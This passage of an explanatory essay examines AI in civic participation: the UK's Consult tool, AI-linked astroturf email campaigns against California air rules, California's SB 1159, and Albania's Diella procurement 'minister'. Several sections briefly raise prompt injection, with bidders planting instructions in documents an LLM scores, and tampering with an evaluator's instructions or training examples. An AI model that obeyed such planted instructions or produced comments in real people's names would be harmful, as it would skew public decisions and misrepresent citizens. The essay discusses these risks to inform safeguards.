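The UK government credits Consult with sorting more than 50,000 replies to the water review in two hours, for £240. The commission's breakdown shows that 48,345 of the 50,114 replies, or 96 percent, came through campaigns run by four organisations. Two of these campaigns, with a total of 4,146 replies, didn't follow the official questions, so the commission dealt with them separately. Policy experts read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and charities one by one.

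Most members of the public had no such guarantee. If the 22 hours of checking were one person's time, that was enough to check roughly 3,400 to 4,200 replies at the speeds in the other two trials. There are good reasons to read a regulator's 80 pages more carefully than a campaign form, but the result is that a person reads organisations' replies, while most citizens' replies are only labelled by the AI.

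Campaigns can also raise the count for a theme, even to the top of the list, by suggesting it to their supporters, whether the supporters write their own replies or use software to mass-produce them. The commission noted where campaign replies had greatly increased the numbers, a simple safeguard that other departments could adopt. Planted instructions are a risk for Consult, as they are for the Habermas Machine.

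Sorting responses can't fix a badly chosen set of questions. The benefits consultation didn't ask about some of the government's most disputed plans, including tighter rules for a disability payment. Of 47,983 replies, 33,200 (about two thirds) answered surveys written by three other organisations instead of the government's questions, according to *Green Paper responses published as DWP switches to guerilla tactics*, on the claimants' advice site Benefits and Work. Better labelling of answers to the official questions would not have shown ministers what most respondents wanted to discuss. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Government Response to the Pathways to Work Consultation* covers these campaigns in a separate section.

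### Should a language model do this work at all?

The philosophers Seth Lazar and Lorenzo Manuali think LLMs should be kept well away from formal democratic decisions. In *Can LLMs Advance Democratic Values?* (2024), they consider proposals to use LLMs to summarise what citizens write, combine their opinions and predict their preferences. One of their objections is that some parts of democracy are valuable in themselves, not just for their results, and automating them can destroy that value. Another is that people with unequal power and deep moral disagreements need fair and transparent procedures, which LLMs may displace. They would rather use LLMs in the informal public sphere, where people look for information, organise and hold leaders to account.

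The first objection, applied to Consult, is that a consultation is supposed to make officials listen. A minister who reads that 9 percent of people mentioned regulation learns something, but hasn't had to consider anyone's argument.

The usual reply is that people make mistakes too. In DSIT's small test, the two advisers made procedural errors in 29 of 1,200 labels, such as skipping a reply or putting a label in the wrong place, and the AI made none. Overney (2025) points out in *Designing for Constructive Civic Communication* that human analysts also have prejudices and that the loudest groups can distort what they hear. Overney adds that governments often make no use of the written feedback they collect.

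This answers the objection about accuracy well. The realistic alternative to Consult is a contractor with a spreadsheet, not a minister reading 6,000 letters. It answers the point about listening less well, because that depends on what officials do with the time they save. In Scotland, officials said they spent it considering what the replies meant for policy. When DSIT used Consult's theme-finding software on 800 replies about digital inclusion, staff still had to read every reply to write the report. Both cases are compatible with most of what Lazar and Manuali want to protect. Their objection applies in full if officials stop reading the replies and rely on the dashboard.

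Members of the public seem to make a similar distinction. The *AI Social Readiness Advisory Label*, from the British innovation charity Nesta, records the views of 144 people who discussed Consult in 18 small groups. They strongly supported it, and they welcomed the human oversight and its use to assist officials' judgement rather than replace it. They may not support a version with much less checking.

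### Losers' consent

Most consultations disappoint someone. Political scientists call it losers' consent when people who didn't get their way still accept a decision as legitimate. This consent depends heavily on whether they think the process was fair, which an F1 score doesn't measure.

*AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could help with this by dividing 181 paid online participants into four groups. One group had a 45-minute voice interview with an AI about their lives and their views on work policy, another used an interactive map of other people's opinions, a third did both and a fourth did neither. People who used the map voted on a proposal, such as a $30 minimum wage, and saw where an LLM had placed everyone on a scale from opposition to support. They then explored the profiles of three people with different views, which included recordings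 of those people describing their experiences, and finally saw the decision.

Every participant faced decisions that went against their stated preferences. Those who had used the map still considered the process more legitimate, trusted it more and understood other people's views better. They were not consistently more curious about their opponents or more willing to talk to them, and the map sometimes made divisions more obvious. The decisions had no real consequences, so the experiment can't show how people would react to a decision that harmed them, such as a road closure that drove away a shopkeeper's customers.

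Still, it suggests a use for Consult's labels that the government has largely ignored. The dashboard is for officials, but a council could also publish the replies under each theme, with names removed. That could partly help the residents Overney describes, who feel that they send their feedback "into a void". The parent who wanted the high street closed could read what the carers and van drivers had written, and check whether her own point was there.

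### American rulemaking and the courts

In the United States, courts can overturn a federal agency's rule if the agency fails to deal properly with public comments. Agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and invite comments, and the Administrative Procedure Act requires them to use reasoned decision-making. In August 2026 former federal officials warned that courts might overturn rules made with the help of AI, according to *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), the Society of Environmental Journalists' summary of a Bloomberg story. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to classify each comment as supporting, opposing or neutral about a proposed rule. The Department of Transportation uses AI agents to categorise comments and detect their sentiment.

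Hans van Oostrom, who directs an AI centre at the University of Florida, told Bloomberg that it is generally impossible to understand how most current AI systems reach their conclusions. That would be a serious problem if the AI wrote the justification for a rule, but it matters less if the AI only sorts the comments, because the agency doesn't have to justify how it sorted them.

The missing theme is probably the larger danger. American courts expect agencies to respond to significant comments, however few people make them. One engineer who finds an error in a safety calculation can matter more than 10,000 people who write "I oppose this". If a tool labels both comments "opposes", the agency learns almost nothing about the one it must answer. An agency could reduce the risk by having staff read every comment that contains data, a legal argument or a point the software can't assign to a theme.

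In its record of the tool on 14 May 2025, DSIT acknowledged legal concerns about how to use AI while making sure that officials properly read and consider all responses, and said it was working on them with lawyers. The same day, the government announced in a press release that Consult would soon handle major consultations "without officials manually reviewing every response individually". DSIT offers no appeal against Consult's output, on the grounds that the tool makes no decisions. Someone who thinks Consult misread their response has to complain to the department that ran the consultation, and would first have to find out which themes the tool had assigned to the response.

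## The Southern California air board: mass emails before a vote

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, voted 7–5 against new fees on gas furnaces and water heaters. Before the vote it had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the plan, sent on behalf of a public affairs consultant through CiviClick, a company that calls itself an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". The campaign became news in February 2026, when the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* reported that at least three of the supposed senders denied writing to the agency.

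In the earlier cases, a government or a research team chose the software that combined people's views. Here the software belonged to one side of the argument. There was no set method for combining views, so each board member decided privately how much the mass emails should count.

### The rules and the campaign

The agency's staff had worked for nearly two years on changes to Rules 1111 and 1121. The changes would have encouraged manufacturers to sell more electric heat pumps, with targets of 30 percent of heater sales by 2027 and 90 percent by 2036. Manufacturers would also have paid $50 to $500 for each gas appliance they sold, and would probably have passed the cost on to customers, according to Alison Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, published by Canary Media. Homeowners could still have chosen gas, as South Coast AQMD stressed when it revised the proposal.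 The agency estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 premature deaths and more than 10,000 new cases of asthma.

Matt Klink, the consultant, described his campaign in a sponsored interview, Campaigns & Elections' *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California Scored an Unexpected Victory*. He wanted "real emails from real voters", and CiviClick guaranteed him results. When the agency amended the rules halfway through, its staff objected that people were commenting on the old version, so CiviClick ran a second round, which produced three times as many emails as the first. If the total of 20,000 covers both rounds, the first produced roughly 5,000 and the second 15,000. Chazz Clevinger, CiviClick's chief executive, said the company had contacted more than half a million people from its own database. About one in 25 of them would have had to respond to produce 20,000 emails.

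Klink is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra, the parent company of the gas utility SoCalGas, which opposed the rules. He did not answer when the Los Angeles Times asked who paid for the campaign. His firm's link to Sempra is a reason to ask whether Sempra paid, but it doesn't show that it did.

| Question | What is documented | What is disputed or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Who organised the emails? | Klink, through CiviClick | Who paid |
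| Did the named senders agree? | Two said yes and three said no | Everyone else |
| Did AI write them? | CiviClick sells AI tools for writing messages | Clevinger says AI did not write these; the Sierra Club's campaigner doubts him |
| Did they change the vote? | Most agenda items attract only a handful of comments | Agency insiders say "almost certainly"; the spokeswoman would not comment |

It is still unclear whether AI wrote the emails, though much of the later coverage treats the question as settled. Clevinger denied using AI to write the letters only after the first article appeared, and said confidentiality agreements prevented him from explaining how the company had produced them. CiviClick advertises an AI message generator with "auto-randomizing" text, according to Joe Wilkins's *Barrage of Emails From AI Politics Platform Defeats Clean Air Initiative*, and Clevinger boasted in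 the sponsored interview of "personalized 1-to-1 messages" instead of form letters. Either an LLM or a template that shuffles sentences written by a person could produce such messages. The agency examined language patterns and metadata and found the emails suspect, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, but it did not conclude that AI had written them.

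Consent matters more here than authorship, because a resident whose name appears on a letter she never approved has the same complaint regardless of who wrote it.

### What five replies can show

The agency's staff contacted 172 people whose names were on the emails. Of the five who answered, two confirmed that they had sent a message and three said they knew nothing about it.

Three out of five is 60 percent, but with so few replies the true share could be very different. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 15 to 95 percent. If only 15 percent of all the senders would deny the message, a random group of five would still include three or more deniers about once in 40 tries, and if 95 percent would deny it, the group would include three or fewer about as often. For 20,000 emails, that range is about 3,000 to 19,000 unauthorised messages.

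Even this range is too narrow, because it assumes that the five people who replied were a random sample of everyone contacted, and the other 167 never replied. People whose names were used without permission may have been more likely to reply, or they may have deleted the agency's message as spam. Without any assumption about those who didn't reply, anywhere from 3 to 170 of the 172 emails could have been unauthorised.

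Clevinger suggested that the three people might have forgotten their messages, which is possible because approving a ready-made letter takes seconds. But a message that people can forget so easily is weak evidence that they cared much about the rules.

Other oddities suggest carelessness more clearly than forgery. Takemura reports that one email thanked the agency's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his own staff had drafted. Several messages under different names came from the same CiviClick address, which looks suspicious but could happen if a platform sends letters for its users.

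If 100 people had replied and 60 had denied sending anything, the interval would have narrowed to roughly 50 to 70 percent. At the same response rate, the agency would have had to contact about 3,400 people to get 100 replies, and it still wouldn't know whether the people who replied were typical. CiviClick could settle the matter faster by showing when and how each person agreed.

If the three people remember correctly, the evidence shows only that some messages were unauthorised. Mary Nichols, who chaired California's state air board for 17 years, claimed more than that when she wrote in the Los Angeles Times of a "flood of fake comments". Her request that prosecutors find out where the names came from was better justified.

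### Whether the emails changed the vote

Everyone who says the emails mattered most has an interest in saying so. Klink credited CiviClick with "the ultimate difference" in what was effectively an advertisement. The agency insiders belong to an organisation whose staff had just lost a fight over rules they wrote. Clevinger said his side "won by one vote", but the margin was two. One switched vote would have produced a 6–6 tie, and two would have reversed the result.

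The board also faced a lot of pressure unrelated to CiviClick. SoCalGas and its allies had encouraged mayors to write, testify and pass resolutions against the rules, and Klink counted almost 40 local governments among the opponents. Antonio Villaraigosa, a candidate for governor, asked the board to reject the rules two days before the vote, according to San Diego Voice & Viewpoint. In the Orange County Board of Supervisors' press release *The People finally win with latest AQMD ruling* (2025), air board members on the winning side credited "more than 250 people" who spoke out, a number closer to the turnout at a hearing than to 20,000 emails.

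Riverside County's *Supervisor V. Manuel Perez Stands with Local Policymakers in the Coachella Valley* (2025) records that Perez voted no because of the financial burden on homeowners and small businesses. His colleague Janet Nguyen gave a similar reason. Both could have held that view without opening any of the emails. But the emails could also have made it politically safer to act on that view, and a board member might not be able to say whether they affected her own vote. Nobody recorded how much weight board members gave the emails, so nobody can now remove the doubtful ones and recalculate the decision, as an analyst could with Polis votes.

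After the vote the board sent the proposals back to a committee. When Takemura wrote, around March 2026, the agency had given no date for reconsidering them.

### From form letters to language models

Astroturfing, a paid campaign made to look like spontaneous public opinion, is much older than LLMs. The largest known American case came in 2017, when the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was considering repealing net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic. Telecoms companies hired public relations firms, which flooded the FCC with comments in the names of fake and dead people, according to Techdirt's *NY AG Doles Out Wrist Slap Fine To Companies* (2023).

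New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake. About 8.5 million of them came from the broadband industry's campaign, which had paid marketing firms to recruit genuine supporters. Several of these firms made up people's consent instead. The investigation did not find that the broadband companies knew about the fraud, so the penalties fell on the contractors. A single college student submitted another 7.7 million fake comments in support of net neutrality, using software to invent the names.

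That arrangement is a useful precedent for Southern California because a contractor with a target to meet can invent support that its client sincerely believes is real and has paid for. This doesn't mean that CiviClick did so, but a consultant's belief in his "real voters" can't replace records of consent.

Many of the FCC comments used identical text, which made them easier to spot, but a language model can word each comment differently. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used one to write 1,001 comments on an Idaho proposal about Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and submitted them to the federal government. They made up more than half of the comments received, and people who tried to tell them from human-written ones did no better than chance.

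*The potential impact of emerging technologies on democratic representation* (2023), by the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, describes a 2020 field experiment that compared how often state legislators answered human-written and AI-written emails. Students wrote letters on six political issues, and GPT-3, an early LLM, produced more letters from those examples. Kreps and Kriner sent more than 30,000 emails to about 7,000 legislators, choosing at random who received which kind. Legislators answered about 17 percent of the human-written emails and 15 percent of the AI-written ones. On three of the six issues, the difference was not statistically significant.

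Today's models write much better than GPT-3, so the gap has probably shrunk. The experiment is good evidence that officials can't screen out AI-written letters by reading them. But a reply shows only that an office thought a message deserved an answer, not that anyone changed a vote. Each legislator also received only a few emails, so the experiment is weak evidence about what happens when 20,000 arrive before a decision.

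In a later case in North Carolina, CiviClick sent emails in support of a gas pipeline, and two county commissioners replied to people they took for constituents. Takemura, citing E&E News, reports that these people hadn't sent the messages and didn't know what the commissioners were talking about. The commissioners discovered the deception by sending the kind of reply that the experiment had used to measure it.

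Better-behaved AI models would not prevent such campaigns, as Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue about mass submissions in general. A request for one polite letter about heating costs gives a model no reason to refuse, and nothing in the request shows whether a resident or a contractor will sign the letter.

### The Bay Area and Ohio

A similar dispute reached the San Francisco Bay Area, where the local air district plans to phase out gas water heaters, eventually in 2.8 million households. At least 85 emails against the rule came from a software company that uses AI and was working for the Bay Area Council, a business group, according to Miranda Green's *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (2026). The company's platform, Speak4, advertises custom AI-written letters. Ten people told the San Francisco Chronicle that they hadn't written the letters sent in their names,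 and one of them called the letter "forged". The Council denied using AI. In spring 2026 the district's staff recommended delaying the rule by a year.

Green found in lobbying disclosures that the oil company Chevron, a member of the Council, gave the Council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026. The Council didn't answer when she asked what the money was for. If Takemura is right that the emails were sent in 2025, the payment came after them. The payment may show that Chevron supported the Council's wider campaign against the rule, but it doesn't show that Chevron paid for the emails.

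Ohio officials have received apparently fake comments that promote fossil fuels and attack clean energy. Some of the supposed authors never authorised the comments, and others may not exist. Regulators have done little in response, according to *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026), a summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists.

Most of these cases involve fossil fuel interests, but the method would work for any cause with money, and the student who supported net neutrality needed very little money to use it.

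### California's response

In February 2026, the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, and others asked California's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate (Sierra Club, *Advocates Call on CA Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate*, 2026). State lawmakers made the same request in March (Sierra Club, *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign*, 2026). Takemura reported around then that no formal investigation had begun.

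The legislature acted faster. Senator Christopher Cabaldon cited the air board case when he introduced Senate Bill 1159, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026. No legislator voted against it in any roll call listed in LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026). The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) makes three main changes:

- Nobody may knowingly use AI to pretend that a real person contacted a government agency.
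- AI systems don't count as "persons" or "members of the public" under the state's laws on records, meetings and rulemaking, so an agency doesn't owe them an answer.
- People may still use AI for their own comments, including as assistive technology, if the volume and frequency are reasonably consistent with what a person would normally send.

If Clevinger is right that AI didn't write the air board emails, the ban would not have applied to them, even if every name was forged. It targets the use of AI, although the harm comes from the false signatures. Laws on fraud or identity theft might still apply, and the Sierra Club wanted prosecutors to examine that possibility. CiviClick supports the new law and says it already complies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers crack down on AI used in public comment* (2026).

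Agencies may also use a "disclosure verification tool" to check for AI. The law takes its criteria for these tools from California's AI Transparency Act, which as passed in 2024 covered images, video and audio but not text, so a tool built to those criteria would be of little use for checking an email.

Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed the bill because they thought it would create barriers to participation without doing much about fraud, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The committee then proposed amendments to protect people who use AI for their own comments. The amendments address part of the objection, but an agency still has to judge what "ordinary participation" looks like, and a resident who cares strongly about one rule may write more often than most.

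### What would protect honest participants

Agencies could check identities. South Coast is considering a secure portal that requires human verification, and the Bay Area district may replace email with a web form. But it is hard to check identities without losing people whose views the agency wants. If South Coast had counted only the emails whose senders later confirmed them, it would have kept 2 of the 172 it checked. More people would respond to a confirmation link sent within a minute of their comment, because they would be expecting it. A postcode question, which Planning Magazine's experts suggest as a light check, would stop very little, because a campaign with a voter database already has voters' addresses.

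Stricter checks put off people who fear a data leak, and they can undo much of what online comments achieved. Kelly Hickler, a planning consultant, told the magazine that online comments had opened the process to carers, shift workers and disabled people. An Irish appeals body for environmental information faced the same problem when it stopped accepting appeals by email in April 2026. Its staff worried about accessibility, according to TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026), and one official pointed out that people could paste AI text into the web form. The body still accepts appeals by post and charges €50 for each one. A similar fee for comments would make most astroturf campaigns too expensive to run, but it would also stop many of the people they impersonate from commenting.

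Disclosure puts the burden on the organiser instead. An agency could require anyone who submits more than, say, 100 comments for other people to name the client, hand over the wording and keep a record of each person's consent. This would have answered most of the open questions about the air board. An individual commenting for herself would have nothing extra to do. Small community groups would face some paperwork. A dishonest contractor could forge the consent records, but an auditor could check a sample of them. California's 2019 law on bots requires automated accounts to identify themselves in some political and commercial settings, but neither it nor Senate Bill 1159 would have made Klink name his client.

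Another approach is to stop treating the number of messages as evidence. One opposing email in the file published by South Coast AQMD (2025) claimed that new electric appliances and wiring could cost more than $30,000 per home and raise rents. Whether that is true doesn't depend on how many people repeat it. The staff could investigate the claim once, publish an answer and give the board both the claim and the answer. Software that sorts comments, such as Consult, could help the staff find each distinct argument, though a campaign could also use an LLM to invent hundreds of distinct arguments.

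Counting distinct arguments instead of comments can also disadvantage honest people. The board was also deciding how much residents should pay for cleaner air, and the number of people who object matters to that decision. If a thousand tenants all wrote "I can't afford this," the board would count one argument and miss how many people made it. Cabaldon told Planning Magazine that officials used to learn something from the effort a comment took, and that AI can reduce this effort to zero. Effort was never a fair measure, because a retired homeowner has more time to write than a parent with two jobs, but politicians who can no longer use it need another one.

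A random sample could show what the public thinks. Even if all 20,000 emails were genuine, they came from only about one resident in 850, and a campaign had selected the senders. If the agency had drawn 1,000 residents at random and all of them had answered, it would have known the public's view to within about three percentage points. As with Polis, choosing the participants would also have kept out fake ones. But many residents would decline, and the rest would need time and balanced information to understand rules that took two years to draft. Paying them for a weekend would cost little compared with the $25 billion in health costs that the agency expected the rules to save.

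The sample shouldn't replace open comments, because the only person to notice a mistake in the rules may be a resident who wasn't selected. The agency could use open comments to find arguments and the sample to measure support. This would also protect genuine opponents of a rule. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club warns that as AI comments multiply, all comments become less credible, and officials could dismiss comments they dislike as fake. The two people who confirmed sending emails to South Coast have already had their views associated with a scandal.

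## Albania's Diella: an AI system named minister for public tenders

Diella is an AI assistant on e-Albania, the website where Albanians apply for government documents and services. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama gave it the title of minister and announced that it would take charge of public tenders, the competitions in which companies bid for government contracts. As of November 2026 the government was only about to start building the procurement system that Diella is supposed to oversee.

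The Southern California air board had no agreed way to weigh the emails it received. A tender usually has a formula that turns each bid into points and identifies a winner. People still write that formula, but applying it looks like an ideal job for software.

### How the promise shrank

The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI), which runs the government's digital systems, launched Diella as a chatbot in January 2025. The chatbot used technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Vanguardia's *Diella, la primera ‘ministra’ en Albania de IA contra la corrupción*. AKSHI later added a voice and an avatar of a woman in traditional dress, using the voice and face of the actor Anila Bisha. Bisha sued the government in April 2026. She says she agreed to represent an assistant, not a minister. The government denies misusing her likeness.

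Rama announced the appointment on 11 September 2025. Diella would assess each bid "independently and objectively", according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), and tenders would become "100% free of corruption". A week later the government played a recorded speech by Diella's avatar in parliament. Opposition members banged on their desks, and the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026).

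The opposition Democratic Party called the appointment "unconstitutional" (MIR Online, *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?*). The party also asked whom the police would arrest if Diella made a mistake or helped someone commit fraud, and whether it would be the programmer (El País, *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa*, 2026).

The decree that set up the post gives a partial answer by stating that Rama "assumes responsibility for the establishment and functioning" of the virtual ministry, according to Kayser-Bril's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*. This leaves a human in office, which weakens the constitutional objection but also makes Diella's title largely ceremonial. Diella has no ministry building, staff or budget. It also has no vote, unlike Kazakhstan's SKAI, the next case.

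Over the following year the government promised less and less. Rama said in remarks published by El País in February 2026 that Diella would process data quickly but that he was not delegating final decisions to it. In March he set 2027 as the deadline for AI in procurement and admitted that Albania did not yet meet EU standards in this area (NOA's *Anëtarësimi në BE/ Rama* (2026)). In September Reida Kashta, the head of the Public Procurement Agency, told the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network that the project was "still in development". Officials had only just finished drafting its technical specifications.

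In November 2026 the government presented a new model of centralised procurement. According to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, technology would support every step, but people would still make the decisions. Rama said that people would be able to check the process by hand. Albeu quoted him as adding that, "contrary to what was said at the beginning", the process would "not be closed off on Diella's screen".

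The government's narrower promise is better than its original one, under which a losing company would have had to accept a chatbot's judgment.

### What exists, what is planned, and Gjoni

For now, Diella helps people find services on e-Albania. The avatar has also spoken at international conferences, according to Jakes, in *New York Times*. The planned procurement work is more varied:

- **Paperwork.** Each company would have a virtual file that draws on more than 40 public registers, so it would no longer have to collect certificates before bidding.
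- **Risk analysis and drafting.** The software would look for signs of trouble and help to prepare tender documents.
- **Oversight of the tender itself.** Diella would oversee the technical specifications, the calculation of budget ceilings and the evaluation of bids.

The first of these is the easiest to defend, because a company can see that its tax certificate is missing from its file and complain. It would have much more trouble noticing that software had scored its bid six points too low.

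In November 2026, Rama announced a second AI system, Gjoni. He said it would soon join Diella and focus "specifically on a range of procurement processes", and that the two together would have much greater control over tenders. He did not explain how they would divide the work. Rama hopes that people will come to believe in "rightful winners and deserving losers" after a period in which losing companies check every page. That would be a form of losers' consent, and Rama is right that companies will want to see the evidence first.

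Economy minister Delina Ibrahimaj has said the government aims to bring AI into procurement by next autumn, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*. It could start with the risk analysis. A tool that flags suspicious tenders for a human investigator would probably be more useful than an AI minister that awards contracts, though far less ambitious.

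Some outside praise for Diella seems premature. Koha, a Kosovan outlet that carried the New York Times report, writes that in December 2025 experts at the German Council on Foreign Relations credited the AI ministry with more efficient and impartial tender decisions. Officials were still drafting the system's specifications months later, so it is hard to see which decisions the experts could have meant.

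### Where the goals enter a tender

El País quotes the avatar's reply to its critics: "My loyalty is mathematical." Even if that were literally true, and nobody could bribe, threaten or befriend the software, officials could still decide who wins at any of three points before it scored any bids.

The first is the specification, which describes what the government wants to buy and who may sell it. Suppose a health ministry needs software for patient records and requires suppliers to have installed such a system in three Albanian hospitals in the past two years. If only one company has done so, no other company can compete, even though the requirement may sound prudent.

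The second is the budget ceiling, the most the government will pay. If the work costs €2 million and the ceiling is €1.7 million, honest companies stay away, and the contract may go to a company that expects to charge for extras later. If the ceiling is €3 million and only one company qualifies, it can ask for €2.9 million.

The third is the weight given to each criterion, which also determined the town's choice between a closure and new signals. Suppose bid A earns 90 points for price and 60 for quality, while bid B earns 70 for price and 85 for quality.

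| Weight on price | Bid A | Bid B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 60 = 81 | 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 85 = 74.5 | A |
| 40% | 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 60 = 72 | 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 85 = 79 | B |

The winner changes when price carries about 56 percent of the weight. An official who knows roughly what each company will offer can therefore choose the winner by setting the weight, even if the system that calculates the scores can't be bribed.

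Even the list of bidders can affect who wins. Many tenders calculate price points by dividing the lowest price by each company's price. Suppose A asks for €1.4 million, B for €1.8 million and a third company, C, for €1.26 million. C gets 100 points for price but only 40 for quality, while A and B still get 90 and 70 for price. If price has a weight of 55 percent, B wins with 76.75 points, A has 76.5 and C has 73.

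Now suppose C withdraws. A then has the lowest bid and gets 100 points for price, while B gets about 78, so A wins by 82 to 81. Anyone who could persuade or frighten C into withdrawing would decide who wins the contract, even though C would not have won it.

A tender based only on price would have no weights to argue about and no quality marks for an official to raise for a favoured bidder. But buyers often have good reason to consider quality too, because the cheapest records system, for example, may lose data.

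Rama's list of tasks for Diella includes specifications, ceilings and evaluation, so the government evidently knows where the weak points are. AI could help with some of them. It could compare a draft specification with thousands of earlier ones and flag any requirement that only one company has ever met. It could also show how much the weight on price would have to change to produce a different winner. However, it can't work out from the data how much a country should pay for better quality, and somebody has to decide that before scoring starts.

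Using a language model to score the quality of bids would add another weakness, because companies could write instructions to the model into their bids, as participants could in the Habermas Machine. A company bidding for a €59 million contract has a much stronger reason to try this than someone giving an opinion on parking.

### The investigation of Diella's builders

In December 2025, Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors (SPAK) announced a large operation against an alleged criminal network at the top of AKSHI. According to Tirana Times (2025), eight people faced security measures, and the agency's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy, Hava Delibashi, were under house arrest. Prosecutors suspect the two women of belonging to a group that systematically manipulated tenders.

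SPAK accuses two businessmen, Ergys Agasi and Ermal Beqiraj, of creating the group and of using violence and hostage-taking to manipulate AKSHI's tenders (Politiko's *A criminal group at the head of the AKSHI*). Both avoided arrest in December. Police caught Agasi near the port of Durrës on 26 August 2026. The investigation covers 19 procedures with a total budget of about 5.9 billion lek, or €59 million, according to Proto Thema's *Χιονοστιβάδα αποκαλύψεων στην Αλβανία*. Agasi, Karçanaj and Delibashi deny the accusations.

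The Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a network of investigative journalists, published further details in August. As IntelliNews summarises them, prosecutors say senior officials rigged tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, some of them in cash hidden in wine boxes. They also suspect that someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur in 2025 and threatened to kill him to force him to withdraw appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. The authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property, vehicles and money.

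Prosecutors had charged the director, her deputy and two company owners, but OCCRP reported that they had not yet indicted anyone. House arrest and seizure orders apply while an investigation continues. They show that the authorities take the suspicions seriously, but neither they nor the charges establish guilt. A court would have to test the evidence at trial.

There is also no sign that anyone used Diella to commit a crime, and its own development was not among the suspect tenders. The scandal proves little about the software, though much of the coverage focuses on the irony of a corruption scandal around an anti-corruption minister.

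If the allegations are true, the group's methods included bribing officials and terrorising a competitor. An AI evaluator would not have stopped either, even if it made no mistakes, because it would have chosen a winner from the remaining bids using the criteria the officials had set.

### Capture through the agency or the supplier

AKSHI, the agency that built and operates Diella, reports to the prime minister's office. AKSHI also buys technology from private companies, so if Diella evaluated bids, AKSHI would control a system that helped choose among the agency's own suppliers.

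Kayser-Bril, who heads journalism at the German research group AlgorithmWatch, argues that this could make corruption safer. Officials who favour a company now have to persuade colleagues, any of whom might expose them. If outsiders can't audit the system, someone could change its code or plant slanted examples in its training data, and the favoured company would win "without leaving a trace".

The change could be small. In the three-bid example, B beats A by a quarter of a point. Suppose somebody adds one line to the model's instructions telling it to treat experience with existing government systems as a sign of quality, and A's quality mark rises from 60 to 65. That adds 2.25 points to A's total, and A wins. The line looks reasonable, and whoever added it might have been sincere, so an investigator who found it could not easily prove corruption.

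Kayser-Bril wrote two weeks after the announcement, before the government had published details of how the system would work, and described a risk, not something that had happened. "Without a trace" is also an overstatement, because software can record every change to its instructions and who made it, which no one can do for a private conversation. But the record only helps if the agency under suspicion doesn't control it.

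The foreign suppliers create a different conflict of interest. If Albania put its cloud services out to tender, software that depends on Microsoft and OpenAI could help compare Microsoft's bid with those of its rivals. The losing bidders could fairly complain even if nobody at either company cheated. A supplier could also update the model between two tenders, and the same bid might then receive different marks.

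In *Technological Development in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Denis Jukni accepts that a small economy can't build all the technology itself and suggests that Albania learn to audit algorithms, manage its own data and avoid unnecessary dependence on one supplier. For Diella, an inexpensive first step would be to have an independent body run old tenders through the system with the companies' names removed or swapped. Any change in the scores would show that the names had influenced them.

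### Testing the case for the project

The best argument for Diella is that it could reduce favoritism in a small country where officials know the bidders. "We are a country of cousins," Rama has often said, and he argues that technology has no friends to favor. Standard procedures and digital records would leave officials less room to help a relative. MIR Online points out that the e-Albania site has already reduced face-to-face contact between citizens and officials.

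The government also has to satisfy the European Union, which it hopes to join by 2030 and which wants Albania to reduce corruption first. Andi Hoxhaj of King's College London, quoted by MIR Online, said that if Diella can serve that goal, "it's worth exploring". But in its 2025 report, the European Commission also asks Albania to align fully with the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Letting Diella award contracts alone would have fit poorly with that request, which may help to explain why the government scaled back its promise.

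Rama argued in November that procurement is already better than its reputation, and he had figures to support this.

| Measure | Albania | Rama's comparison | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedures without prior notice or competition | 2.4% last year | 31% in Albania in 2012 | Whether the competitions were honest |
| Contracts that attracted one bid | 23% in 2025 | 32.3% in the EU | Whether the other bidders were real rivals |
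| Contracts won by small and medium-sized firms | 93% | 46% in the EU | How much money the contracts were worth |
| Score from SIGMA, which assesses public administration for the EU | 81 out of 100 | Highest average in the region | Whether a particular tender was fair |

The fall from 31 to 2.4 percent is impressive if the two figures count the same things. The comparison of small firms is much weaker, and Rama concedes that the EU's economy has a different structure. All four measures also fail to detect collusion, since a tender with two bidders counts as competitive even if one has agreed to lose.

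Rama compared procurement scandals to failed surgery, which makes the news while 60,000 successful operations a year do not. That is a fair warning against judging a whole system by its worst case. But patients and their families usually find out when an operation goes badly wrong, whereas a well-rigged tender looks like an honest one. The number of tenders that cause no scandal is therefore weak evidence of how many were honest.

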